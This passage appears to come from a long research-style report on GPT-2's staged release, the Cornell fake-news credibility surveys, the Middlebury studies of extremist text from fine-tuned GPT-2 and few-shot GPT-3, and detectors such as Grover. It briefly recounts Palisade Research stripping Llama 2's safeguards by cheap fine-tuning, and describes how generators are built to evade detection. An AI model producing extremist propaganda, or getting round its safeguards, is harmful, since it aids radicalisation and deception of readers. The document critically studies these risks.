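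OpenAI had not said beforehand what score, or how much misuse, would make it stop the release. A better reason for releasing the model was that other organisations had published larger ones since August, so withholding GPT-2 would have protected almost nobody. OpenAI said it had kept to its original sequence anyway to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

### Publication norms and later judgements

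The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include OpenAI, hosted a discussion of publication norms with the company in March 2019. In June they began a joint project on what researchers should ask themselves before publishing and how they might decide. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the project was still at an early stage in November, but Salesforce had already drawn on it when deciding to publish its language model CTRL. Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's director of research, who co-wrote the 2018 report, called the GPT-2 release a useful experiment that had revealed many subtle difficulties.

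Some other developers were also cautious about releasing their models. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Grover in steps, and the language-software company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. The start-up AI21 Labs released its text generator only in a size no larger than the GPT-2 and Grover models already available.

Poor communication limited coordination between organisations. Before the announcement, OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories were about to publish something similar, and it later struggled to learn how replication efforts were going. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommended better channels between organisations. The Brown researchers had also tried several times, without success, to reach the GPT-2 team with technical questions.

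Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community and treats the GPT-2 release as one of three attempts to control how researchers share their work. He found minor successes but slow progress and considerable resistance. He attributes this to researchers treating a finished model as part of a scientific result, so that others must be able to download the model to check the result, even though it is also a machine that anyone can use. On this account, a single laboratory that withholds a model breaks the rules of its own field, and its restraint works only if other laboratories join in.

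In 2024, Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision. In Willison's summary, Clark had been right about the kinds of harm to expect but wrong about their timing. Clark concluded that people should be wary of using imagined future risks to justify present policy, and warned that governments rarely give up powers. He still supported OpenAI's 2019 call for governments to monitor the development and effects of AI more systematically.

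Many people remember the episode as a false alarm. In April 2026 surprisetalk (2026), a user of the discussion site Hacker News, reposted a *Slate* article under the headline *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*, although OpenAI's February 2019 announcement did not contain the words "too dangerous". One commenter put the episode first in a list of "classic OpenAI moments" of exaggeration.

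## Whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories: the Cornell experiments

OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 partly because it feared people would believe news stories the model wrote. In the summer of 2019 Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, and Miles McCain, a privacy advocate who founded the group Politiwatch, began testing whether people would. Kreps's research funds paid for the work, and OpenAI gave them early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement. Miles Brundage, by then an OpenAI employee, joined them as a co-author of *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), which reported three experiments.

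| | Seized ship, hand-picked stories | Migrant caravan | Seized ship, unselected stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (2019) | July to August or September | September | October |
| GPT-2 versions | 355 million, 774 million, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 355 million, 774 million, 1.5 billion |
| Selection | The best few of 20 or 25 | The best of 20 for each outlet | None |
| Readers | About 500 per version | 1,506 | About 200 per version |
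| Real article for comparison | Yes | Yes | No |

### Hand-picked stories about a seized ship

Kreps and McCain envisioned propaganda in which a person would invent an event and write the opening of a news story about it, and GPT-2 would write the rest. The lie would be in the opening, so the body only had to be plausible enough to keep readers from doubting it.

The Cornell researchers took their opening text from a *New York Times* article of May 2019, in which North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations protested against the American seizure of a cargo ship, the *Wise Honest*. Most Americans already disliked North Korea, but their level of concern could change. The share who named it their country's greatest enemy fell from 51 per cent in 2018 to 15 per cent in 2019, so a foreign government might hope to influence how concerned they were.

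Majalla's *Not Your Father's Bots*, a reprint of an article Kreps and McCain wrote for *Foreign Affairs*, describes the first survey. They had the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue the first two paragraphs of the *Times* article 20 times and kept the three most convincing continuations. They recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read the two real paragraphs, followed by either the rest of the *Times* article or one of the three continuations, and rated the story very credible, somewhat credible, not very credible or not at all credible.

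The real article seemed credible to 83 per cent of its readers, the best GPT-2 story to 72 per cent and the worst to 58 per cent. About a quarter of the real article's readers said they would share it on social media, and about the same proportion of the worst GPT-2 story's readers said they would share that story.

Kreps and McCain repeated the survey with the two larger versions. Solaiman and colleagues put the overall results at about 66 per cent for the 355-million version and about 75 per cent for the larger ones, which was statistically similar to the real article. That similarity is weak evidence, because only about 100 people read each story, and with groups of that size a gap of up to about eleven percentage points could be due to chance.

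The stories were often poor. According to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, the researchers threw out continuations with bad grammar, false facts or sudden changes of subject, such as one that drifted into recipes for Easter cake. Their examples of factual errors they screened out include a congressman who chaired a nonexistent "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee" and the claim that "DPRK" stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Yet both errors appear in the stories that the appendix prints as the ones people read. The selection was evidently looser than the researchers described, and most readers still found the stories credible.

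### What picking by hand does to the result

Choosing the best stories imitates what a propagandist would do, but makes models hard to compare. Suppose one in ten of a small model's stories is convincing, against three in ten of a larger model's. The chance of getting at least one convincing story out of 20 is 88 per cent with the small model and 99.9 per cent with the larger one, so a survey that shows readers only the best story from each would find almost no difference. This may be why one story from the 774-million-parameter version scored higher than the stories from the largest version.

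The larger model would save the propagandist work by producing fewer bad drafts to read, but the surveys did not measure this. They also did not record how long the selection took, so they cannot show whether generating and sorting 20 drafts was quicker than having a person write one false story.

The opening was also true. The United States had seized the *Wise Honest*, and people who had heard about it were right to find that part credible. Some read three sentences of *Times* reporting before they reached anything by GPT-2. None of the three experiments used an invented opening, so they did not test the propaganda that Kreps and McCain had imagined. The experiments showed that GPT-2 could continue a true story without losing most readers' trust.

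The appendix is also inconsistent about when the surveys of hand-picked stories took place. According to its text, people rated the 355-million version on 24 July, the largest on 10 August and the 774-million version on 9 September. Its table gives 1 July, 24 July and 10 August. The ratings are the same either way, but OpenAI released the 774-million version in August, so if the text is right, the ratings of that version came too late to inform its release.

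### The credibility index

In October Kreps and McCain tested GPT-2 without a human editor. OpenAI used each version to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of the same *Times* article. A short program deleted advertisements, newsletter sign-ups and unfinished last lines, but it did not reject any story. About 200 people rated each version, each reading a different story.

Readers rated the story's believability, accuracy and clarity, each on a scale from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total, which could range from 3 to 12, to an index from 1 to 10, in effect subtracting 2.

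The average index was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. A score of 6.91 out of 10 corresponds to an average answer of 2.97 on the original scale, so a typical reader found the stories "somewhat" believable, accurate and clear. The score does not mean that 69 per cent of people believed them. The average answer for the 355-million version was 2.69.

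Many readers noticed mistakes and excused them. One reader of a story by the smallest version objected that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but others judged by whether the events sounded like something President Trump would do, and one relied on "gut feelings". Solaiman and colleagues reported that larger models improved more in accuracy than in believability or clarity, and that believability mattered more to readers. The index was therefore poorly suited to comparing models, since the largest improvement was in accuracy, which readers cared about least.

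### Why a gap of 0.19 was weak evidence for release

OpenAI cited the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the largest. Kreps and McCain had found that this difference was not statistically significant, which can mean that the two models are about equally good or that the study was too small to detect a difference.

The reliability statistics in the appendix imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. With 200 readers per version, the true difference between the two largest versions could plausibly have been anywhere from roughly −0.2 to 0.6 points. The largest version might have been no better at all, or it might have improved by almost as much as the 0.65 points that separated the two smaller versions, a gap that Kreps and McCain had found to be significant.

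Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents, but still concluded that the largest version did not have a significantly higher capability for misuse. That conclusion went beyond their evidence, which was limited to a single news story and did not cover spam, impersonation or floods of fake comments.

The evidence that the largest version's advantage lay in its best texts is also weak. Of the 200 people who read its stories, 38 gave an index of 9 or 10, compared with 28 for the 774-million version. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Each story also had only one reader, so there is no way to tell whether a high score was due to a good story or a generous reader.

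This experiment also had no comparison with human writing. If a real article had scored 7 with the same readers, GPT-2 would have nearly matched the *Times*, but if it had scored 9, a larger model would have had a lot of room to improve. False stories by paid writers would have been an even better comparison, because they are a propagandist's alternative to GPT-2.

Kreps and McCain can answer some of these criticisms. They ran the October experiment because their surveys using hand-picked stories had hidden differences between models, and it covered the whole range of output. They also published their stories and questions, which is why others can find the flaws. The decision to release the model was OpenAI's. Two hundred readers per version was a reasonable number for testing whether GPT-2 could sound credible at all, but too few to show that two versions were equally safe.

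### Partisans, warnings and immigration

The migrant-caravan experiment tested whether the stories changed readers' minds, using a subject that divided Americans much more than a seized ship. Kreps and colleagues took reports about Central American migrants from the left-leaning *Huffington Post*, the Associated Press and the right-leaning Fox News, and had the largest GPT-2 continue the first sentence of each. Two people ranked 20 outputs by quality, and the researchers used the best. Each participant read a real report, a GPT-2 version, or a GPT-2 version with a warning that it might contain false or misleading information. The researchers did not name the outlets.

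Even a story chosen as the best of 20 could contain serious errors. The Associated Press version ended with the president of Ukraine holding a meeting before Trump's rise, and the Fox version mentioned law enforcement inside NASA.

Kreps and colleagues report in their summary that people most trusted the real story that suited their politics, although they had to work out its slant from the text. Republicans readily accepted the warning on the *Huffington Post* version. Democrats also trusted that version less when it carried a warning, but the warning made no difference to their view of the Fox version, which they already hardly believed. The warning mentioned doctored images and false attributions as well as AI-generated content, so the experiment cannot show how people would react to a label saying only that a machine wrote the text.

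No version of the story changed people's views on how much immigration there should be or their support for a border wall. Republicans favoured the wall and Democrats opposed it whatever they had read.

This is fairly good evidence that reading one short article does not change an opinion people already hold firmly. It is weaker evidence about propaganda campaigns, which repeat a message for months and may have other aims. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain pointed out that the Russian organisation behind much of the misinformation in the 2016 American election wanted to entrench people's views more than to change them. They added that a campaign might produce so much noise that people stop listening. Neither effect would show up in a survey that people answer a minute after reading one story. Later researchers tested GPT-3's persuasiveness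 more directly.

### Who the readers were, and what "credible" measures

More than half of the participants had a college degree, compared with about a third of the US population, and about half were Democrats, compared with 32 per cent in a 2018 national survey. Kreps and McCain argued that better-educated people should be better at spotting errors, so the general public would probably find GPT-2 even more credible. The caravan experiment supports this argument, since both Democrats and people with degrees were harder to convince.

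How participants read may have pushed the results in the opposite direction. Mechanical Turk workers earn more if they finish quickly, and people who skim a story will miss its contradictions. The hand-picked surveys included a question to catch inattentive people, but it could not show whether someone had read the article carefully. People also skim news online, so the ratings may fairly reflect how they would react there, but not how well they could judge the text if they tried.

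The surveys did not test whether people can recognise machine-written text. Participants were asked how credible a story was, but not whether a person or a machine had written it. MIT Technology Review nevertheless reported that readers had believed GPT-2's output to be genuine news articles nearly as often as those from the *Times*. The abstract of the published paper also states that people are largely incapable of telling machine-written text from human-written text. The nearest evidence is that no participant in October suggested in their written comments that a machine was the author, but nobody had told them that this was possible.

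### Recognising machine-written text in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies do ask people whether a person or a program wrote a text, and most people do badly. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. Only two of the 24 results on text were clearly better than guessing. In one, Hungarian readers were right 66 per cent of the time about whether a person or a program wrote a story. In the other, women chatted with a partner who might be a person or a program. Those who knew this beforehand were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who did not. The Cornell participants, like most people reading the news, had no such warning.

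The review probably makes people look somewhat worse at recognising AI-written text than they are, because many of the studies were tiny and results from so few people are rarely clearly better than guessing. In one study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme recognised AI-written personal statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy, but two people were too few for the result to pass the statistical test.

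*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 people could not distinguish news texts by six language models from those by human writers. Even texts from models with about seven billion parameters, small by current standards, passed as human. The conclusion may well be right, but the study is weak evidence for it. Only about 2 per cent of the texts were written by people, so there was little to compare the machine-written ones with. The reported figures are also inconsistent. The study gives a total of 2,318 judgements but says each participant made at least five, which would make at least 5,270.

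People also tend to assume that a person wrote what they are reading. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants correctly identified 67 per cent of the human-written posts but only 43 per cent of the AI-altered ones. Telling the model not to sound like AI did not reliably make its posts harder to detect. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, participants recognised 53 per cent of the posts written under that instruction, which tied for the highest rate of any instruction.

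People can get better at recognizing AI-written text with practice. Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) usually found the AI-written text in a pair more readable, and wrongly took readability as a sign of a human author. Those who were told after each answer whether they were right relied less on readability.

People who often use language models are the best at recognising AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge English non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI models. Four people who rarely or never used such models for writing caught 57 per cent of the AI articles but also mistook about half of the human ones for AI, roughly what guessing would produce, yet they were confident in their answers. Five people who often used the models for writing caught 93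 per cent and rarely mistook a human article for AI. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. They looked for words that models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and for vaguely optimistic endings.

Russell and colleagues had chosen these five people for their skill, finding one excellent judge and then recruiting four others with a similar background. Even so, one of them caught only 17 per cent of the articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model released during the study, and none of the ones o1-pro had written to sound more human.

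## Language models and extremist propaganda: the Middlebury studies of 2019 and 2020

A government that spreads false news needs readers to believe a particular story, but an extremist group often doesn't. Its members crowd into forum threads and the comments under popular videos, where a post only has to roughly fit the conversation and push the group's line. A model that got its facts wrong, as GPT-2 did in the Cornell surveys, could still be useful for writing such posts.

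Jason Blazakis, Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California made this argument in *The Industrialization of Terrorist Propaganda* (October 2019), which Solaiman and colleagues printed as an appendix to OpenAI's report. Blazakis directed the institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, one of OpenAI's four research partners. McGuffie was the center's deputy director, and Newhouse studied online extremism there. According to the institute, the three expected extremists to adopt language models early because such groups depend on spreading their ideas and already used automated tools to do it.

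### Four ideologies, four models

Newhouse and colleagues thought an extremist group could use generated text to introduce recruits to its ideology, or to signal to existing members by inserting extreme text into an otherwise normal conversation. Both uses require text that is consistent with the ideology, so the researchers tested whether fine-tuning would make GPT-2 produce such text.

The researchers compiled four collections of texts. The white-supremacist collection consisted of manifestos by five people who had carried out or attempted mass shootings. The Islamist one contained English translations of several years of speeches by the leader of Islamic State. The anarchist one contained minor manifestos and articles, an introductory book and 22 issues of a radical environmentalist magazine. The researchers found little recent Marxist-Leninist writing by groups outside government, so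 they used works by Lenin and Mao, Muammar Gaddafi's *Green Book* and a 1988 treatise by Peru's Shining Path.

They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection. They reported training each copy for 500 epochs (complete passes through the texts), a number they said they chose to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples. That many passes through a small collection would normally cause overfitting, so they may have meant 500 training steps, which are much smaller. This matters because a model that had memorised its sources would reproduce their vocabulary perfectly, and the researchers did not report checking the output for copied sentences.

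The researchers gave every model the same unfinished sentence about the state of the world to complete. They used the last sentence of the result as the next prompt, did this three times, and joined the four pieces. This gave them about 50 texts per model, each long enough to show whether the model kept to its subject. They also generated several dozen texts without a prompt.

### Measuring ideology by vocabulary

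Newhouse and colleagues wanted to know whether the texts were ideologically consistent, but they considered any direct "ideology score" difficult to produce and often imprecise. They therefore measured the models' word choices as a proxy.

The first measure, term frequency–inverse document frequency (tf-idf), identifies the words that are characteristic of one set of texts. It multiplies how often a word occurs in that set by a weight that shrinks as the word appears in more of the other sets. Suppose there are five sets, one from each of four fine-tuned models and one from ordinary GPT-2. In the Marxist-Leninist set, "people" occurs 100 times and "proletariat" 30 times. Every set contains "people", so its weight is the natural logarithm of 5/5, which makes its score zero. Only the Marxist-Leninist set contains "proletariat", so its weight is the natural logarithm of 5/1, about 1.61, and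 its score is about 48. These counts are invented, but the researchers used tf-idf to list the top ten words for each model. Ordinary GPT-2's words covered many subjects, while those of the fine-tuned models matched their ideologies.

The second measure, topic clustering, groups the texts without information about which model wrote them. A program looks for words that tend to occur together, treats each group of such words as a topic, and assigns every text to the topic that fits it best. The researchers set the number of topics at four, so the program would have found four in any set of texts. The test was whether those topics matched the four ideologies.

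Newhouse and colleagues saw clear clusters when they plotted the texts, but the word lists they printed for each topic separate only two of the four ideologies well. One topic is plainly Marxist-Leninist, with "imperialism", "proletariat" and "bourgeoisie", and another is plainly Islamist. A third mixes "european" and "nation" with "anarchist", and the fourth consists of everyday words such as "say", "time" and "get". The researchers acknowledged that right-wing extremism did not stand out as a topic.

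Even a perfect separation would have had more than one explanation, because the collections differed in period and genre as well as ideology. Translated speeches about a holy war will differ from Lenin's writing whatever a model has learned about either ideology. Word counts also ignore word order, so randomly shuffling all the words in one of these texts would make it unreadable but barely change either measure. The Islamist example that the researchers printed is somewhat like a shuffled text, since it has the right religious and military vocabulary but makes little sense. The anarchist example is a passage about income inequality that could have appeared in a mainstream magazine.

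Word counts also cannot distinguish an argument for a position from an argument against it. Newhouse and colleagues noticed that one text from the white-supremacist model attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to its usual targets. They traced this to a manifesto whose author had set out his opponents' arguments in order to answer them. The model had reproduced these arguments as though they were the author's own.

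The measures were still a sensible first check. If GPT-2 had kept writing about unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on a few manifestos, the word lists would have shown this. They show that the models picked up the subjects and vocabulary of their sources, but they provide little evidence of whether a sympathiser would have found the texts convincing. Solaiman and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the center had confirmed that fine-tuning on narrow collections tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human. The center's report contains no human judgements that could confirm this. The center did find that fine-tuning made the texts much harder for one detector, Grover, to catch.

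### GPT-3 and a handful of examples

A year later OpenAI gave the center access to GPT-3 through a programme for academics, and two of the three researchers repeated the exercise without fine-tuning. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) only wrote prompts and read the model's responses.

McGuffie and Newhouse began by asking GPT-3 plain questions about extremist groups, without giving it any examples. The questions covered a Russian mercenary company, an American neo-Nazi group and QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal that Donald Trump was supposedly fighting. The researchers judged the answers generally correct but gave no count of right and wrong ones. GPT-3 could have learned the information from its training text, roughly 500 billion words from the web, which would have included a good deal about such groups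 and presumably some writing by them. It is hard to establish how much extremist writing such collections contain, and *Beyond the pale* (2026) could give only a lower-bound estimate.

The next test came closest to a controlled comparison. When asked about QAnon with no examples, GPT-3 gave neutral answers that leaned towards the facts. McGuffie and Newhouse then repeated the questions after three example questions answered from a believer's point of view, which took a few seconds to set up. This time the model answered as a believer throughout, even on more detailed questions that the examples had not covered.

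When prompted with part of a thread from a defunct neo-Nazi forum, GPT-3 continued the discussion in the voices of several users. It could also write new threads from a one-line description of the subject. Given two real Russian comments as examples, it wrote hateful comments in Russian from English descriptions, though it made more grammatical mistakes than in English. Prompted with the opening paragraph of one manifesto, it wrote others in several styles.

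McGuffie and Newhouse could describe exactly how this differed from their earlier work.

| | GPT-2 in 2019 | GPT-3 in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | A large collection of texts for each ideology | A few posts, paragraphs or answered questions |
| Preparation | 10 to 12 hours of training for the white-supremacist model | Writing the prompt |
| Technical skill | Enough to fine-tune a model | None, for someone with an account |
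| Style of the output | Always like a manifesto | Threads, comments, answers or manifestos |
| Changing the ideology | Train another model | Change the examples |
| Where the model runs | On a computer the user owns or rents | On OpenAI's computers |

Few-shot prompting required less technical knowledge than training a model. Training required knowing how to prepare a collection of texts, run the training and judge when to stop. Few-shot prompting instead required knowing what a typical post looks like, which a committed extremist already knows. The hours of training it saved were the least important difference, since each ideology needed only one run, which could be left overnight on the modest machine the researchers had rented to imitate a group without state backing.

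### Safeguards and copies without them

GPT-3 was easier to use than a downloaded model, but its users had less privacy. McGuffie and Newhouse called OpenAI's preventive measures strong but did not say which ones they meant. OpenAI's service had returned the extremist texts they asked for, so the protection probably came mainly from controlling who got an account and monitoring how it was used. They did not try to get past these controls as an outsider would have to, so their praise is an untested opinion.

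They worried more that someone else would build a comparable model and offer it without filters. They thought extremists would likely succeed in using such a model after very little experimentation. In 2020, running one still took the resources of a large company, which limited who could offer it.

That limit has since weakened. Baele and Brace (2024) write in *AI Extremism* that developers of the main public models have added safeguards since the GPT-3 study, but that anyone can download other capable models and change them. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, did this with Meta's Llama 2. GPT-3 had seemed to make fine-tuning unnecessary, but a little of it, at almost no cost, removed Llama 2's built-in safeguards, and the altered model would write hate speech and help plan a killing.

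### Radicalisation without readers

McGuffie and Newhouse wanted to assess both GPT-3's writing ability and how effectively its output could contribute to radicalisation, the process by which a person becomes committed to violent extremism. They used the Danish security service's definition, which describes someone who comes to question the existing order, adopts a black-and-white view of the world, builds an identity on it, feels personally responsible for changing things and becomes willing to use violence.

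From the research on this process they drew four criteria. Extremist content is more dangerous if it

- builds a strong group identity, with several voices inside a narrow range of opinion;
- makes a movement look large and active, even when it is small;
- lets people take part anonymously, so that they take part more;
- repeats stories and information that shape how people think, feel and act.

The criteria are sensible and explain why the researchers paid so much attention to forum threads. A thread in which six invented users agree with one another meets the first two. But McGuffie and Newhouse never scored any text against them. They concluded from their own reading that GPT-3 could produce a believable imitation of an extremist community and that this would help such a community recruit. Moreover, anonymity is a feature of the forum and would be the same whoever wrote the posts.

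McGuffie and Newhouse had no measurements from earlier research linking reading propaganda to radicalisation. They acknowledged that the internet's role in producing violence is still hard to describe precisely, and that much of the research consists of case studies. No responsible researcher would expose people to propaganda to see who turned violent, either. But it was feasible to survey whether people found the texts authentic. The center had planned such a survey of experts and lay people in 2019, and McGuffie and Newhouse were still recommending one as future work in 2020.

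Neither study compared the output with propaganda written by people, so readers have to judge it from the printed examples, which were selected to some extent. McGuffie and Newhouse took each GPT-3 example from the first or second attempt at a prompt, a much stricter rule than the best-of-20 selection in the Cornell surveys. This still makes the model look slightly better than it is, and they also chose which prompts to print. However, a propagandist could get better texts than these by trying each prompt more times.

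Their statement that GPT-3 was significantly better than GPT-2 at producing extremist text has a similar weakness. They did not put the two models through the same test, and they dropped the vocabulary measures used in 2019, so the comparison depends on their own impressions. They are probably right, because they are specialists who read such material professionally and GPT-3 was a far larger model, but the studies do not show how large the improvement was.

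### The argument from cost and skill

Much of this criticism does not affect McGuffie and Newhouse's main finding, that extremist text had become easy and inexpensive to produce, because that finding does not depend on raters. Comparing the steps they followed in 2019 with those they followed in 2020 shows that a group would no longer need a programmer or a collection of texts. The group could then use automation to spread the results.

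This is the best-supported claim in either study. How much it matters depends on whether the work of writing ever limited extremists. A group that wants to circulate a manifesto can copy an existing one. It is harder to get people to read the manifesto and to keep the group's accounts open. Websites catch many fake accounts by signs other than wording, such as how fast they post or how many share an internet address, and generating text more easily does not help a group avoid this kind of detection.

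Conversation is different, because a copied post rarely fits the thread. Someone who wanted to make an inactive forum look busy with 30 invented members, each posting ten times a day, would need ten hours a day to write the posts at two minutes each. If a model wrote them and the person only had to glance at each one for 15 seconds, the work would take 75 minutes. If only one post in four were usable, the person would have to check 1,200 drafts, which would take five hours. The time saved therefore depends heavily on the share of usable output, which neither Middlebury study measured.

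McGuffie and Newhouse also noted that a flood of machine-written propaganda might fail because extremists distrust outsiders. Once they know that machines can write like them, they may start to suspect one another and trust only people whose identity they can check. But distrust of mainstream sources also leaves people open to anyone who offers an alternative, and a machine can produce one faster than human writers can. Both effects could well occur together, with small, wary groups becoming more closed while newcomers in open forums are easily taken in.

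### A test on experts

A team led by Stephane Baele at the University of Exeter later ran the kind of survey that Middlebury had proposed, though only with experts. *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (Baele, Naserian and Katz, 2025) reported the results, which Baele had earlier summarised in a guide for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. That guide presents fine-tuning for extremist text as something nobody had yet evaluated, although Middlebury had tried it in 2019 without asking anyone to judge the output.

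The Exeter team fine-tuned GPT-3, deliberately using only the time and resources an extremist group might have. The team then used it to generate thousands of texts in the style of white supremacists, Islamic State magazines and incels (an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships). Much of the output was junk that nobody would have believed. Most of the rest became credible only after someone who knew the jargon corrected small mistakes, such as places that did not fit the story. A small minority needed no correction. The model was good at insults and short anecdotes but got worse as texts grew longer.

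The team then recruited academics who had published research on the language of Islamic State or of incels. In the first task, they judged whether each text came from the community in question, without knowing that a model had written some of the texts. They attributed the fake Islamic State paragraphs to the group 87 per cent of the time, and the genuine ones 86 per cent of the time. In the second task, they knew that some texts were machine-written, but they did only slightly better than guessing and had little confidence in their answers.

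This is much stronger evidence than either Middlebury study produced, because the judges were independent and compared the texts with genuine ones. The first task is easier for a forger, since a good parody would also be recognisable as Islamic State's style, so success on the second is more convincing. However, the 87 per cent can hardly describe raw output full of junk. The experts presumably saw texts that had been sorted or corrected, in which case the result reflects a person and a model working together. The number of judges was probably small, since few scholars have published on the language of these groups. Their failure to spot fakes also does not show that the texts were persuasive.

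In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the Exeter researcher Baele agrees with McGuffie and Newhouse that language models save extremists the time, money and skilled staff that have always limited how much propaganda they can make, although their use of AI so far remains "sporadic and disjointed". McGuffie and Newhouse thought that short prompts were already enough for GPT-3 to produce text that would pass in far-right communities. Baele disagrees, arguing that members would quickly spot an imitation by a model without fine-tuning, because such communities have their own slang and habits and developers usually filter extremist material out of the training text.

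The Exeter survey does not settle this, because it did not include texts that GPT-3 wrote from prompts alone. Later work offers Baele some indirect support. *IYKYK* (2025) tested seven newer models, without further training, on posts from a white-supremacist forum and an incel forum. The best models scored 64.4 and 80.0 per cent at finding the in-group language, measured by F1, which falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. Recognising slang is a different task from writing it, but a model that misses some of a group's vocabulary will probably also misuse some of it.

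Long-standing members may notice a wrong word in machine-written propaganda that a curious newcomer would miss, and Middlebury was partly worried about newcomers. Baele expects groups to divide the writing between people and machines accordingly. Groups that take pride in their theology may refuse to leave it to a machine. A group's official website would carry a small amount of human writing, while an unofficial channel linked from it could consist entirely of machine-written posts.

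## Detecting machine-written text: Grover, GLTR and OpenAI's detector

Once anyone can download a language model and fine-tune it on manifestos, as the Middlebury researchers did, nobody can stop it from producing propaganda, but websites might still recognise the propaganda when someone posts it. In 2019 the prospect of detection appealed to both sides of the argument over GPT-2. If detectors worked, laboratories could publish their models with less worry, and websites would have some protection even against a government that had trained its own model. Detection also looked feasible, because a language model picks its words by a mechanical procedure, and a computer can search for traces of that procedure. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, suggested that websites scan news articles as people upload them, much as YouTube scans videos for pornography.

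### Three ways to build a detector

Solaiman and colleagues sort detectors into three kinds. The simplest is a word-count classifier. Its developer collects texts by people and by the model, and a computer counts the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each. It then weights each word by which group uses it more. The resulting classifier is small, takes little computing power to run and contains no language model.

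A probability test uses the language model itself to calculate how likely each word in a text was, given the words before it. Sampling methods favour likely words, while people regularly use words to which the model assigns a low probability, so a text made up almost entirely of likely words is suspicious. The test needs a threshold but no training.

To build a fine-tuned detector, a developer takes a language model and trains it further on labelled texts until it classifies a text as human-written or machine-written instead of predicting the next word. The detector can use word order, grammar and any other feature that separates the two groups, although the developer may not know which of these it relies on.

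Simple detectors sometimes beat more elaborate ones. When GPT-2 picked each word from the 40 most likely, OpenAI's word-count classifier was right 93 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the model that wrote the text. A probability test using the largest GPT-2 was right 83 to 85 per cent of the time.

### Grover

Zellers and colleagues, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, borrowed threat modelling from computer security and described fake news as a contest between two players. The adversary wants to produce false stories that will go viral or promote a cause, and that look real to readers and software. The verifier, which tries to tell these stories from real ones, has unlimited real news but few examples of any one adversary's work, because a website gets these only by catching and blocking an account.

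To study the contest, they built a strong adversary called Grover. Because GPT-2 was hard to steer, Grover treats a news article as five fields: the website, date, authors, headline and body. During training, it learned to predict a random group of each article's fields from the others, so a user can fill in any of the fields and have Grover write the rest. In one example, the user supplies a website, a date and a headline linking vaccines to autism. Grover writes the article, invents an author, and then replaces the headline with one that fits the article better. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the largest GPT-2, and was trained on 120 gigabytes of news.

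Zellers and colleagues then asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate real news, articles from known propaganda sites, and Grover's versions of both. Three workers rated each article, with 100 articles of each type. Grover's imitations of real news scored lower than the originals, but its rewritten propaganda scored higher, averaging 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness compared with 2.19 for the originals.

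The improvement is probably real, but it is weak evidence that readers would believe the rewritten articles more. Raters judged whether an article read as though it came from a trustworthy source, which mostly measures style, and a model trained on mainstream news should write in a more respectable style than a propaganda site. The rewritten articles also matched their headlines slightly less well, scoring 2.64 out of 3 for consistency against 2.85 for the originals, so a propagandist who used the model would lose some control over the message in exchange for more polished writing.

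Zellers and colleagues trained several detectors on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, and tested them on 8,000 others. The best, a fine-tuned copy of Grover, was 92 per cent accurate at telling articles by the largest Grover from human ones, where guessing would score 50 per cent. They report 73 per cent for the best alternative in their summary but 70.1 per cent in their detailed results.

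A Grover detector was right about 90 per cent of the time when it was the same size as the Grover model that wrote the articles, more than 98 per cent when it was larger and less than 81 per cent when it was smaller. An adversary with more computing power than the verifier would therefore have a clear advantage.

Zellers and colleagues thought Grover detected its own articles well because sampling leaves a detectable pattern in the text. If the adversary uses nucleus sampling at 0.96, Grover never picks the least likely words, which together hold 4 per cent of the probability at each step. A person who chose words exactly as often as the model predicts would still pick one of these words 4 per cent of the time, so the chance of avoiding them for 100 words in a row is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7 per cent. A detector can measure this difference only if it calculates nearly the same probabilities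 as the model that wrote the text, as another Grover does.

Sampling from all the words closes the gap, but the article then drifts further from human writing as it gets longer. Grover trained only on human writing, so after an odd word choice it has to continue from a text unlike any it has seen. Detection was hardest between these extremes, when nucleus sampling used a threshold of roughly 0.94 to 0.98.

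The detector reached 92 per cent accuracy under favourable conditions. Zellers and colleagues tried to keep the detector and the writer separate by using copies of Grover saved at different points in the same training run, but the two were still closely related. The detector also had thousands of articles known to come from the writer. With only a handful, it did little better than guessing unless it could also learn from articles by a smaller Grover model. With those additional articles and 16 to 256 examples from the writer, it reached about 78 per cent.

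### Releasing generators to help defenders

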